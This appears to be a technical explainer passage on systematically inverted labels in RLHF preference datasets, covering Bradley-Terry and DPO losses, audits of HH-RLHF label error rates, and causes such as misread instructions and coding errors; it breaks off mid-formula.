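# Systematically inverted labels in preference datasets and how to detect them

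## What is an inverted preference label, and how does it differ from noise?

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt an annotator (a person or an AI system) judged better. Companies that build language models collect these labels in bulk from paid workers, users and other AI systems, and train their models to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Some labels name the worse answer. Occasional mistakes of this kind are noise, and they mostly average out over a large dataset. Labels are inverted when a particular annotator picks the worse answer more often than not, or when most annotators do so on a particular kind of question. Inverted labels don't average out, because they consistently favor the worse answer.

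*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. A user asks how to study for a test efficiently. One answer suggests splitting the material into smaller parts, reviewing it every day, avoiding distractions and getting enough rest. The other answer is only "That's a tough one," but the dataset marks it as the preferred answer.

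### How a judgment becomes a training signal

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model that offered two replies at each turn. The crowdworkers picked the more helpful and honest reply and marked how strongly they preferred it. The researchers dropped comparisons with the weakest preferences and stored the rest as binary choices of equal weight, so strong and mild preferences look identical in the data. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen reply was only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

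To learn from such choices one needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and sets

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The chance that a person picks the first answer depends only on how far its score exceeds the other's. A gap of 0 gives each answer a 50% chance. A gap of 1.39 gives the higher-scoring answer an 80% chance, and a gap of 2.20 gives it 90%. The gap equals the log-odds of the choice, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of picking the first answer divided by the chance of picking the second. So the model already predicts that some labels will go to the lower-scoring answer, most often where the two scores are close.

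Nobody observes the scores, so developers estimate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set it out for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a language model first learns to imitate answers written by people. A second network, the reward model, then learns from preference labels to score answers. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The reward model's training minimises

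$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the recorded winner, $y_l$ the recorded loser and $r_\phi$ the network's score. For each pair one computes the probability that the current scores give to the recorded choice, takes its negative logarithm, and averages. Suppose the network scores the study advice 2 points above the brush-off. A label in favour of the advice would then cost 0.13. The label actually in the dataset costs 2.13, and training reduces that cost by raising the score of "That's a tough one."

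Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They started from the fact that the ideal end point of the reinforcement-learning stage is a model $\pi$ with

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty against drift. Solving for $r$ turns the score into $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when one subtracts one answer's score from the other's. Let $\rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the number of times likelier the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, is to give an answer than the starting model was. Putting the result into the same loss as before gives direct preference optimization, or DPO:

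$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\Big)\Big].$$

The loss falls when training raises the recorded winner's probability, relative to the starting model, by a larger factor than the recorded loser's.

Both losses put the most weight on pairs where the current scores contradict the label. This is sensible when labels are correct, because the model still gets those pairs wrong, but it gives inverted labels the most weight on pairs the model already ranks correctly. If the implied scores favour the better answer by 3 points, the pair's gradient has weight 0.05 when the label is correct and 0.95 when it is inverted.

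### Random error, ties and inversion

An annotator's accuracy $p$ is the probability of picking the answer that is better by a stated standard. Random guessing gives $p=1/2$. The flip rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the correct one, so $\varepsilon=1-p$ for a single annotator whose choices are recorded correctly.

In the familiar case of random error, an annotator labels correctly with probability $p$ above one half, and the mistakes don't depend on what the answers contain. The lower limit is $p=0.5$, for an annotator who clicks without reading. The crowdsourcing literature calls such annotators spammers, and *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) distinguishes them from adversaries, who give wrong answers on purpose.

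Some pairs have no better answer, and $p$ has no meaning for them. In an example Wang and colleagues give from the same dataset, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program. Disagreement over a pair like this is not evidence that an annotator made a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) attributes many such disagreements to personal taste, formatting, and which of two refusals sounds better. Labels on these pairs can still be biased. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some annotators answer without holding any preference, and they found that annotators' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and directionally biased. Such a bias can teach a model a quirk, but the labels aren't inverted, because there is no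 correct answer to reverse.

An annotator is inverted if their probability $p$ of labelling a pair correctly is reliably below one half. Small samples can mislead, because someone guessing at random gets four or fewer out of ten right 38% of the time, but 40 or fewer out of a hundred only 3% of the time. The definition does not depend on motive, so a saboteur and a conscientious worker who has read the scale backwards have the same $p$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes Bradley-Terry models that multiply the score gap by a reliability parameter for each annotator. The parameter is zero for an annotator who guesses and negative for an inverted one, who is wrong most often where the difference between the answers is most obvious.

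An inverted slice is an identifiable kind of pair on which most labels favour the worse answer, whoever gives them. Annotators who are right 85% of the time overall, and so look reliable, may all fall for the same confident, well-formatted mistake. Some crowdsourcing models therefore let an annotator's accuracy vary with the item, including the one used in *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues, 2016). *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a taxonomy of annotator disagreement, distinguishes random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. The errors on an inverted slice are systematic, so a model can learn them.

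### Better by what standard?

All of these definitions depend on what "better" means. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, quote an HH-RLHF pair in which a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The preferred response is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a polite refusal. They read the label as a judgment of helpfulness, which may be defensible, but the label is inverted by a safety standard. Wang and colleagues show a similar pair from the same dataset, in which the user asks for the singer Demi Lovato's address and the refusal is preferred.

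Kumar and colleagues had an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, mark each answer safe or unsafe. It marked 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF safe and 82.2% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, unsafe. Kumar and colleagues call PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels "effectively inverted", which overstates what these figures show. A safe rejected answer doesn't indicate inversion if the preferred answer was also safe, and a harmful preferred answer may still be the less harmful of two bad ones. Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, which made up 8.0% of HH-RLHF and 16.0% of PKU-SafeRLHF. Together, these figures imply that pairs with an unsafe preferred answer and a safe rejected one make up only about 1.8% of HH-RLHF and 0.3% of PKU-SafeRLHF. In most of the other pairs they discarded, both answers got the same mark,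 so a safe-or-unsafe standard can't distinguish them.

The standard can also change within one project. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. When these priorities conflict, a label that is correct for training can be inverted for evaluation.

Sometimes the selected reply is the worse one by design. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic's workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and had to select the *more* harmful reply, and the preference model was trained to give that reply the lower score. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, likewise write the more harmful answer as the "winner" in their notation for harm data. Either convention is fine, but anyone who fed such pairs to the losses above and took "winner" to mean "better"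 would be training on inverted labels.

A wholly reversed dataset is the limiting case of inversion, and the labels alone cannot reveal it. If every winner and loser is swapped, the best-fitting reward model is the original one with every score negated, and its loss is exactly the same. Agreement between annotators doesn't reveal the reversal either. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all of them had the same accuracy $p$ and erred independently, then $p^2+(1-p)^2=0.726$, so $p$ could be either 0.84 or 0.16. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) face the same ambiguity in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*. Their measure of a crowd's quality, the average of $(2p-1)^2$, reaches its maximum of 1 even when the crowd is always wrong, so they have to assume that average accuracy exceeds one half. They mention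 that one could instead define the truth as whatever the majority agrees on. That fixes the sign but makes inverted slices impossible by definition. Outside evidence is a better solution, and just five pairs with known answers would distinguish 0.84 from 0.16 about 97% of the time.

### Why a reliably wrong annotator is worth as much as a reliably right one

Suppose that before the label arrives, either answer is equally likely to be the better one. The label then carries

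$$I(p)=1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information about which it is. Exchanging $p$ and $1-p$ leaves the formula unchanged. At $p=0.9$ it gives 0.53 bits, and at $p=0.1$ it gives 0.53 bits.

| Accuracy $p$ | Bits per label | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | −2.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | −1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | +1.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | +2.20 |

The last column is the weight each vote should get. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) restates a 1982 result of Nitzan and Paroush that when annotators err independently and both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, the rule with the fewest mistakes adds up the votes with weights $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the annotator is right. When $p$ is below one half, the weight is negative, so the vote counts for the other side. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025)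 likewise notes that a consistently wrong expert becomes consistently right when negated.

Weighting each annotator's vote by the log-odds that it is correct, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, can overturn a unanimous vote. If two mediocre annotators with $p=0.6$ and one inverted annotator with $p=0.1$ all choose answer A, their weights are 0.41, 0.41 and −2.20. These sum to −1.39, so answer B is better with probability 0.8.

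Only an annotator who guesses contributes nothing. Subramanian and colleagues saw this in simulation when they added artificial annotators to two medical datasets, flipped the true labels at varying rates, and scored how hard each annotator's labels were to predict from everyone else's. The scores were symmetric about a flip rate of one half, which amounts to pure guessing and made the labels hardest to predict.

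All of this depends on knowing $p$, or at least whether it is above or below one half. Statistical models can sometimes estimate $p$ from how annotators agree and disagree. The annotators must also be independent, which Berend and Kontorovich call the only truly restrictive condition. Ten annotators who share a blind spot provide evidence closer to that of one annotator than that of ten independent ones.

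### What happens when everyone's labels go into one pile

The standard losses have no place for the annotator's identity. As Liu and colleagues note, they assume that one preference mechanism produced every label. To see what that does, let a fraction $q$ of the labels on some kind of pair favour the better answer, and let $d$ be the score gap the reward model learns. The average loss is

$$-q\log\sigma(d)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-d),$$

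and its derivative with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d)-q$. The minimum lies at $\sigma(d)=q$, so the model learns $d=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$.

Suppose 80% of annotators are right 80% of the time, the other 20% are right 20% of the time, and each group supplies labels in proportion to its size. Pooled accuracy is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$, and the learned gap is 0.75, compared with 1.39 from the good annotators alone. If the bad 20% had guessed at random, pooled accuracy would have been 0.74 and the gap 1.05, so inversion shrinks the gap roughly twice as much as guessing does. Information falls by a larger fraction than the gap, from 0.28 bits per label when the annotator's group is known to 0.10 bits when it isn't.

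The better answer still gets the higher score, and a language model trained on those scores moves in the right direction, but only about half as far for the same drift penalty. Larger gaps shrink proportionally more. If the inverted fifth follow Bradley-Terry with the sign reversed and the rest follow it normally, the learned gap can never exceed 1.39, however large the true gap is. A true gap of 4 becomes 1.32, so serious differences in quality look moderate.

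The reward model learns the wrong preference direction wherever $q$ drops below one half. This can happen when inverted annotators are unevenly spread across topics. If the same inverted fifth of annotators supplied 70% of the labels on medical questions, accuracy there would be $0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2=0.38$, and the reward model would learn a gap of −0.49, scoring the worse medical answer higher. A blind spot shared among annotators has the same effect, even when none of them are inverted.

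Overall accuracy can hide inverted labels. Suppose labels are right 80% of the time on 95% of the pairs and 30% of the time on the remaining 5%. Overall accuracy is then 77.5%. If the errors were spread evenly, the reward gap between the better and worse answers would be 1.24 on every pair. With the errors concentrated, the gap is 1.39 on most pairs and −0.85 on the 5% slice, provided the reward model can tell that slice apart from the rest. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards the worse answers in that slice, because they score higher. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same annotators would make the estimate of −0.85 more precise but would not correct it.

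## How many labels in real preference datasets point the wrong way?

Preference datasets rarely include verified correct labels, so researchers estimate how many labels are wrong by comparing them with the choices of another judge, such as a reward model, a commercial AI system or a second group of people. They have done this most often with Anthropic's HH-RLHF. In four such comparisons, the judges disagreed with between 18% and 26% of its labels. Some of those labels may still be right, because the judges make mistakes too. Those that are wrong may be isolated mistakes rather than the result of an annotator or a slice of the data being systematically inverted.

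### Ten reward models against their own training data

In January 2024, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the HH-RLHF training set, changing only the order of the examples. For each pair, they subtracted the recorded loser's score from the recorded winner's and averaged this gap across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, so on average the models scored the recorded loser higher even after training on the opposite label. The pair with the brush-off about studying for a test had an average gap of −5.86, which gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.3% under the Bradley-Terry model. The pair with two similar questions about a running routine had an average gap of almost exactly zero.

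To check whether negative gaps meant wrong labels, they sorted a separate validation set by average gap, split it into groups of 500 pairs, and had GPT-4 choose the better answer in each pair. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of pairs in the lowest group, 54.4% in a group with gaps near zero, and 95.6% in the highest group.

They also split the training set into tenths by average gap and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set. The models trained on the next two tenths were right about half the time, and the rest were useful, although the highest tenth did not produce the best model. When they reversed the labels in the two lowest tenths and trained again, accuracy improved.

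Finally, they reversed the lowest 10% of labels in the full dataset and used the resulting reward model for reinforcement learning. With GPT-4 as the judge, the new language model beat the one trained on the original labels on 66% of harmlessness prompts and lost on 10%. On helpfulness prompts, each won 20% and the rest were ties. *RLTHF* (2025) repeats the reversal with DPO, flipping every label with a negative reward-model gap. This flipped 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, and the trained model's win rate against its starting point rose from 51.0% to 55.7%. In TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, it flipped 20% of the labels, and the win rate rose only from 59.4% to 60.2%.

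### A label can contradict the pattern without being wrong

The below-chance result is not strong evidence of inversion, because the way Wang and colleagues selected the pairs would produce it even if every label were correct. Suppose one annotator prefers detailed answers and labels 75% of the pairs, another prefers short answers and labels the other 25%, and both report their preferences accurately. A reward model trained on all the labels learns to favour detail, so the 25% get negative gaps. A model trained on those pairs alone learns to favour short answers and is right on only 25% of a validation set with the same mixture of tastes. Reversing the labels before training raises its accuracy to 75%, even though none of them was wrong.

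The ten models also don't provide independent evidence, because they were trained on the same labels and differ only in the order of the training data. Their agreement mostly indicates that the result doesn't depend on that order.

This leaves GPT-4's verdicts as the main evidence that the labels are wrong. If GPT-4 is right on 90% of the lowest group, and its mistakes are independent of the annotators', then 16.4% agreement implies that about 92% of those labels are wrong. The second assumption is doubtful because GPT-4 and the reward models may both favor long or polite answers. In that case, sorting by the reward models' scores would put pairs where annotators chose the short or blunt answer in the lowest group, and GPT-4 would disagree with those labels whether or not they were wrong.

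The group of pairs where GPT-4 disagreed most with the labels is also much smaller than the headline 25%. HH-RLHF's test split has 8,552 pairs. If Wang and colleagues validated on all of them, the lowest 500 are about 6% of the total, and the ones among them whose labels GPT-4 rejected are about 5%.

Random mistakes could produce the same result, so it isn't evidence of inversion even if every one of those labels is wrong. Suppose all annotators are right 75% of the time on every pair, their mistakes are random, and the reward models learn the true ranking perfectly. Then 25% of pairs would have negative gaps, giving a flip rate of 25% without any inverted annotators or slices. Sorting the pairs by gap would put the mistakes on the most obvious pairs in the lowest group.

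In an inverted slice, the reward models favour the worse answer, so the method gives positive gaps to the wrong labels and makes the correct ones look suspicious. Reversing the suspicious labels would make every label in the slice wrong.

### What other judges found in the same dataset

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) examined a reward model that the OpenAssistant project had trained on HH-RLHF and three other datasets. On 26% of HH-RLHF pairs, the model gave a higher score to the answer humans had rejected. An earlier version, trained only on the other three datasets, did so on 43%. GPT-4 Turbo then marked each answer for helpfulness and harmlessness, and gave both answers the same marks on 73% of pairs. Among the remaining pairs, it agreed with the human label on 86% of those that both versions of the reward model had ranked as the humans did, but on only 34% of those that both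 had ranked the other way.

Revel and colleagues suggest that the two AI systems share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the annotators'. They warn that using language models to assess other language models can become circular. If GPT-4 Turbo's ties are spread evenly over the dataset, both it and the final reward model reject about 4% of all labels, far fewer than the 26% that the reward model rejects alone.

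Human re-labeling of a small sample gives a figure close to the reward models'. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three members of their laboratory judge 160 HH-RLHF pairs, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data. The annotators could answer that the chosen reply was better, the rejected reply was better, both were good, or both were bad. By majority vote, they preferred the rejected reply on 25% of the pairs and called both replies bad on another 25%. They could have preferred the chosen reply on at most the remaining half, so they contradicted the original label on at least a third of the pairs where they picked a winner.

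With 160 pairs, the margin of error on that 25% is about seven percentage points either way. The three know the field well, but their majority vote is still an opinion, and they disagreed fairly often. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The most recent audit, *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026), also used an AI judge. It looked for labels that conflict with the labels on similar prompts. The researchers gave a language model one labeled pair as an example and measured how much this changed the probability the model assigned to the label on a neighbouring pair. They then had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro check the labels with unusual results, along with a random sample for comparison. In HH-RLHF's test split, Gemini found fault with 31.5% of the flagged labels and 18.4% of the random ones.

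The random sample gives the more useful figure because no filter had picked its labels for looking wrong. But that figure depends heavily on the judge. When Song and colleagues used three AI systems from different families, all three gave the same verdict on only 48% of pairs, and they unanimously confirmed only 38 of 191 reported errors. If they confirmed the same fraction of the random sample's errors, the error rate would fall from 18.4% to about 4%. Requiring unanimity is a strict test, though, and would discard some real errors along with the doubtful ones.

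Evidence from other datasets is thinner. In HelpSteer2, people grade single answers from 0 to 4. Song and colleagues paired top-graded answers with similar answers that had received low grades. An AI judge rated both answers as having the same flaw in 18 of 70 pairs that their method had flagged and in 4 of 70 that it hadn't. The flaws included invented citations and wrong calendar dates. *RE-PO* (2025) gives an example from a dataset based on UltraFeedback, in which the prompt asks for a category number. Both answers give the right number. The rejected one adds a short explanation, but the preferred one continues with a string of unrelated problems, some of them solved incorrectly. These cases show that wrong labels occur outside HH-RLHF, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

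### Most disagreements are not plain mistakes

Yeh and colleagues also read their annotators' notes and sorted the reasons for unreliable labels into six groups. Only the first is plain mislabeling. In their example of it, a user says board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other activities. The reply labeled as preferred offers to design a board game, while the rejected one suggests dancing, a hike or cooking together.

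| Source of unreliability | Pairs with low agreement | Pairs where both replies were bad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabeling | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question or missing context | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria for a good answer | 29% | 25% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful suggestions in both replies | 0% | 39% |
| False or irrelevant content in both replies | 4% | 36% |

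The 2% covers only the pairs on which the three re-labelers disagreed, so it doesn't estimate how many HH-RLHF labels are wrong. The re-labelers would agree on an obvious mistake. Most such mistakes should be in the quarter of pairs on which they preferred the rejected reply, and the breakdown doesn't include those pairs.

Annotators can disagree often without anyone choosing a worse answer. One user asks for San Diego travel tips and gets one reply about Legoland and another about craft beer, and an annotator could reasonably prefer either. When both replies help a user plan a burglary, the annotator still has to pick one, because the original task had no "both are bad" option. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of HH-RLHF's harmlessness data, suggests that such pairs are common. In one sample of 400 items, an annotator rated 184 unhelpful, 162 harmful and only 54 acceptable.

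### Why low agreement is not evidence of inversion

Papers on noisy preference data often begin with agreement rates. Wang and colleagues cite 73% agreement among OpenAI's training labelers and 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) gives 76% for summaries.

If two annotators have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability

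$$a=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2),\qquad\text{so}\qquad 2a-1=(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1).$$

Suppose Anthropic's researchers were right 90% of the time. Since they agreed with the crowdworkers 63% of the time, the crowdworkers would have been right 66% of the time on average, which is mediocre but well above chance. Every worker might be right 66% of the time, or 77% of workers might be right 80% of the time and the other 23% only 20% of the time. Both crowds would agree with the researchers equally often, and two workers drawn at random from either crowd would agree with each other about 55% of the time.

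Telling these crowds apart requires agreement rates for individual pairs of workers, because an average over the whole crowd hides the difference. In the mixed crowd, two good workers agree 68% of the time, but a good worker and an inverted one agree only 32% of the time.

Ties also lower agreement. If neither answer is better in half the pairs and annotators choose at random on those, then 63% agreement overall means 76% agreement on the rest. Two equally good annotators would agree 76% of the time if each were right 86% of the time, so fairly accurate annotators can still have a low overall agreement rate.

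The accuracy of a finished reward model is also a poor guide to how many labels are inverted. Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels at random in four datasets, including HH-RLHF, and trained reward models of several sizes. These models kept between 79% and 95% of the accuracy of models trained on the original labels. Their predictions moved closer to fifty-fifty, but they still usually scored the better answer higher. Predictions moved towards fifty-fifty faster for models trained on HH-RLHF than for those trained on most of the other datasets, which Shen and colleagues take as a hint that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with.

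### Inconsistent annotators and the 18.6% figure

Ghafouri and colleagues compared annotators with themselves, whereas the studies above compare one judge with another. One of their two sources was *PluriHarms* (2026), a set of 150 prompts that range from benign to clearly harmful, each with ratings from 100 annotators. The annotators rated the harmfulness of single prompts from 0 to 100 rather than choosing between answers, so the results apply to preference labels only by analogy.

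Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator, they measured how much the ratings varied within a theme and divided this by the variation within random groups of the same annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings within a theme are as scattered as their ratings of unrelated prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half.

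To see whether this could change a verdict, they repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt's harm rating exceeded 50. Their main result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, however, using only the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% figure seems to come from adding these two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

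Even 11% is hard to interpret as an error rate. *PluriHarms* deliberately favours prompts on which people disagree, so many verdicts are close and a different panel of five could easily reverse them. The measure of inconsistency also has a problem, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator who notices those differences will give more varied ratings, and so look less consistent, than one who marks everything on the theme as dangerous.

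A more direct test used seven pairs of similar prompts. In three pairs, the prompts made the same request in different words, and the same annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One annotator rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. In the other four pairs, a researcher had judged one prompt to be more harmful. Annotators rated that prompt less harmful by more than 15 points in 31 of 392 cases (7.9%). These are reversals on individual items, and nothing suggests that the same people reversed most of their ratings.

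Inconsistency varied smoothly across the annotators, with no clear split between reliable and unreliable groups, and their demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of it. These results don't rule out inverted annotators, because someone who has read the scale backwards can be perfectly consistent. Repeating questions exposes people who guess, but detecting inverted annotators requires comparing their answers with known answers or with other people's.

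### How many labels are wrong, and how many are inverted?

A reasonable estimate for HH-RLHF is that about 5% of labels are clear errors and up to about a quarter are disputable. The lower figure comes from labels that several AI systems all reject. The three rough calculations above give 4% or 5%, but they all rely on AI judges that may share the same biases. Human review supports the upper figure, but it involved only three researchers and 160 pairs. None of these studies had verified answers to check the labels against.

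No comparable estimate exists for inverted annotators. The public HH-RLHF files contain one label per pair and don't identify who gave it, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate an individual annotator's accuracy. That requires multiple labels per pair from identifiable annotators, as in the MultiPref dataset.

The error rates set a rough ceiling on the share of labels that come from inverted annotators. Assuming these annotators get 80% of their labels wrong, they supplied about 6% of the labels if they made all of the clear errors, and about 31% if they made every disputed choice and all of those choices are real errors. The share could also be zero, because ordinary annotators who make mistakes a quarter of the time would produce the same totals.

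The ceiling doesn't apply to inverted slices, because where people and AI judges are misled by the same kind of bad answer, the judge agrees with the wrong label and the audit counts it as correct. Song and colleagues suspect that human graders made a similar mistake in HelpSteer2 by giving top marks to fluent, well-formatted fabrications. Measuring such errors requires questions whose answers the researchers already know.

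## Can misread instructions, data-processing errors or sabotage reverse labels?

All three can reverse labels, but the type of evidence differs for each. One coding error led OpenAI to train a model towards the text its labelers liked least, and another gave top scores to about 2,000 bad answers in a widely used dataset. Annotators have misunderstood instructions and departed from the standard researchers intended, though the best-documented misunderstanding did not fully reverse the labels. Trolls use public chatbots, but even in hostile conversations users' feedback is right more often than wrong. The largest effects come from experiments in which researchers reversed labels on purpose.

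### Two tasks with opposite instructions

Workers can most easily misread instructions when a project gives opposite instructions for similar tasks. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues asked workers on the helpfulness task to choose the better of two replies, and workers on the red-teaming task to choose the more harmful one. The two screens looked very similar, and Anthropic often invited red-teamers to switch to the helpfulness task because red-teaming could be upsetting.

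Red-teamers are told to choose the worse reply, so the training step treats the reply they choose as the worse one. A red-teamer who forgot this instruction and kept choosing the better reply would be an inverted annotator. If they could spot the better reply 85% of the time, their labels would be right only 15% of the time.

Anthropic's quality checks could easily have missed a worker who misread the instructions. Anthropic banned a few workers for very poor data, but it selected workers mainly by how well they wrote and didn't filter them by how often their choices agreed with anyone else's. About 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of the data, an average of about 4% of the dataset each, so a single confused worker with an average output would have inverted most of the labels in that 4%. The public files don't identify the workers, so they can't be used to check whether this happened.

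Even when everyone follows the instructions, labels collected for helpfulness can be inverted for harmlessness, and vice versa. Preference models trained mainly on one did "much worse than chance" at judging the other. When a user asks for help with a crime, for example, the more helpful reply is often the more harmful one. Models trained on both kinds of data learned to be helpful in most cases and to favor polite refusals of harmful requests.

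The red-teaming instruction also made conversations more harmful as they went on, because each one continued from the reply the worker chose. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They recommend having users choose the better reply throughout, which would also remove the reversed instruction.

### Reversed scales and private standards

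Rating scales are riskier than direct comparisons, because a worker who picks the better of two answers has no numbers to misread. If someone using a five-point scale thinks 1 is the best score when it is actually the worst, they give a 2 to an answer that deserves a 4. Every pair built from two of their unequal ratings is then inverted, even though they judged each answer carefully.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper, describes a milder problem with rating scales. Labelers at first rated texts from 1 to 10, and two good labelers often used different parts of the scale even when they ranked the texts similarly. The researchers switched to asking labelers to pick the best of four texts, a comparison that avoids this problem.

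The researchers still got labels that didn't match what they wanted. Their instructions for judging summaries penalized inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying. The model trained on these labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers nevertheless preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. The researchers suspected that labelers mostly checked whether the text was copied, because that is quick.

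Agreement rates fit this suspicion. On Reddit summaries, two labelers picked the same best summary 46% of the time and two researchers 61% of the time, but a labeler and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time. Random choices would agree 25% of the time. The labelers probably shared a standard that differed from the researchers', although the 38% has a margin of five points either way. On the other task with agreement figures, choosing the most positive continuation of a story, the labelers agreed with the researchers slightly more than with each other.

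The summary labels weren't inverted, because 38% is still above chance and the labelers had some reason for their choices. The researchers found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the copying model accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the model before training. But the case shows that a gap in the instructions can shift many annotators' choices in the same direction, and that the shift can go unnoticed until training is over.

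### Does stress reverse a rater's judgment?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that people who label distressing material for long periods start to prefer replies that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. This would be another reason why annotators might drift in the same direction. They collected no data on raters or labels. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence from preference ranking.

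The paper makes five predictions and describes a pilot study. The pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of the open model Tulu 3 and check whether certain features of supportive language can be measured reliably. Even a positive result wouldn't show that stressed raters caused those features. Testing the most direct prediction, that a preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing content, would require records that only the companies have.

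Their illustrative numbers also amount to a bias rather than an inversion. If 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating reply, the overall preference for that reply rises by 3 points. A 50% preference would become 53%, and a reward gap of zero would become 0.12. This shift could reverse the majority only on pairs where unaffected raters favored the other reply by less than 53% to 47%.

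More labels wouldn't remove the shift, and shared working conditions would make it harder to measure. In another of their examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group. Together they provide as much information as 48 independent raters.

### How one coding error reverses thousands of labels

A data-processing error can reverse many labels at once because software applies the same rule to every row, whereas an annotator misjudges pairs one at a time. If a script swaps the columns for the chosen and rejected answers, annotators who were right 85% of the time appear to be right 15% of the time. If someone merges two datasets that use "winner" in opposite senses, every label from one of them is reversed.

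Some coding errors produce noise rather than reversed labels. Labeling tools often show two answers in random order, and if the software loses the record of which one was on the left, it attaches about half the choices to the wrong answer. Accuracy falls to 50%, and unlike a complete swap, the damage can't be undone.

The best-known sign error occurred in OpenAI's 2019 project, although it reversed the reward and left the labels intact. In reinforcement learning, the model is supposed to maximize

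$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

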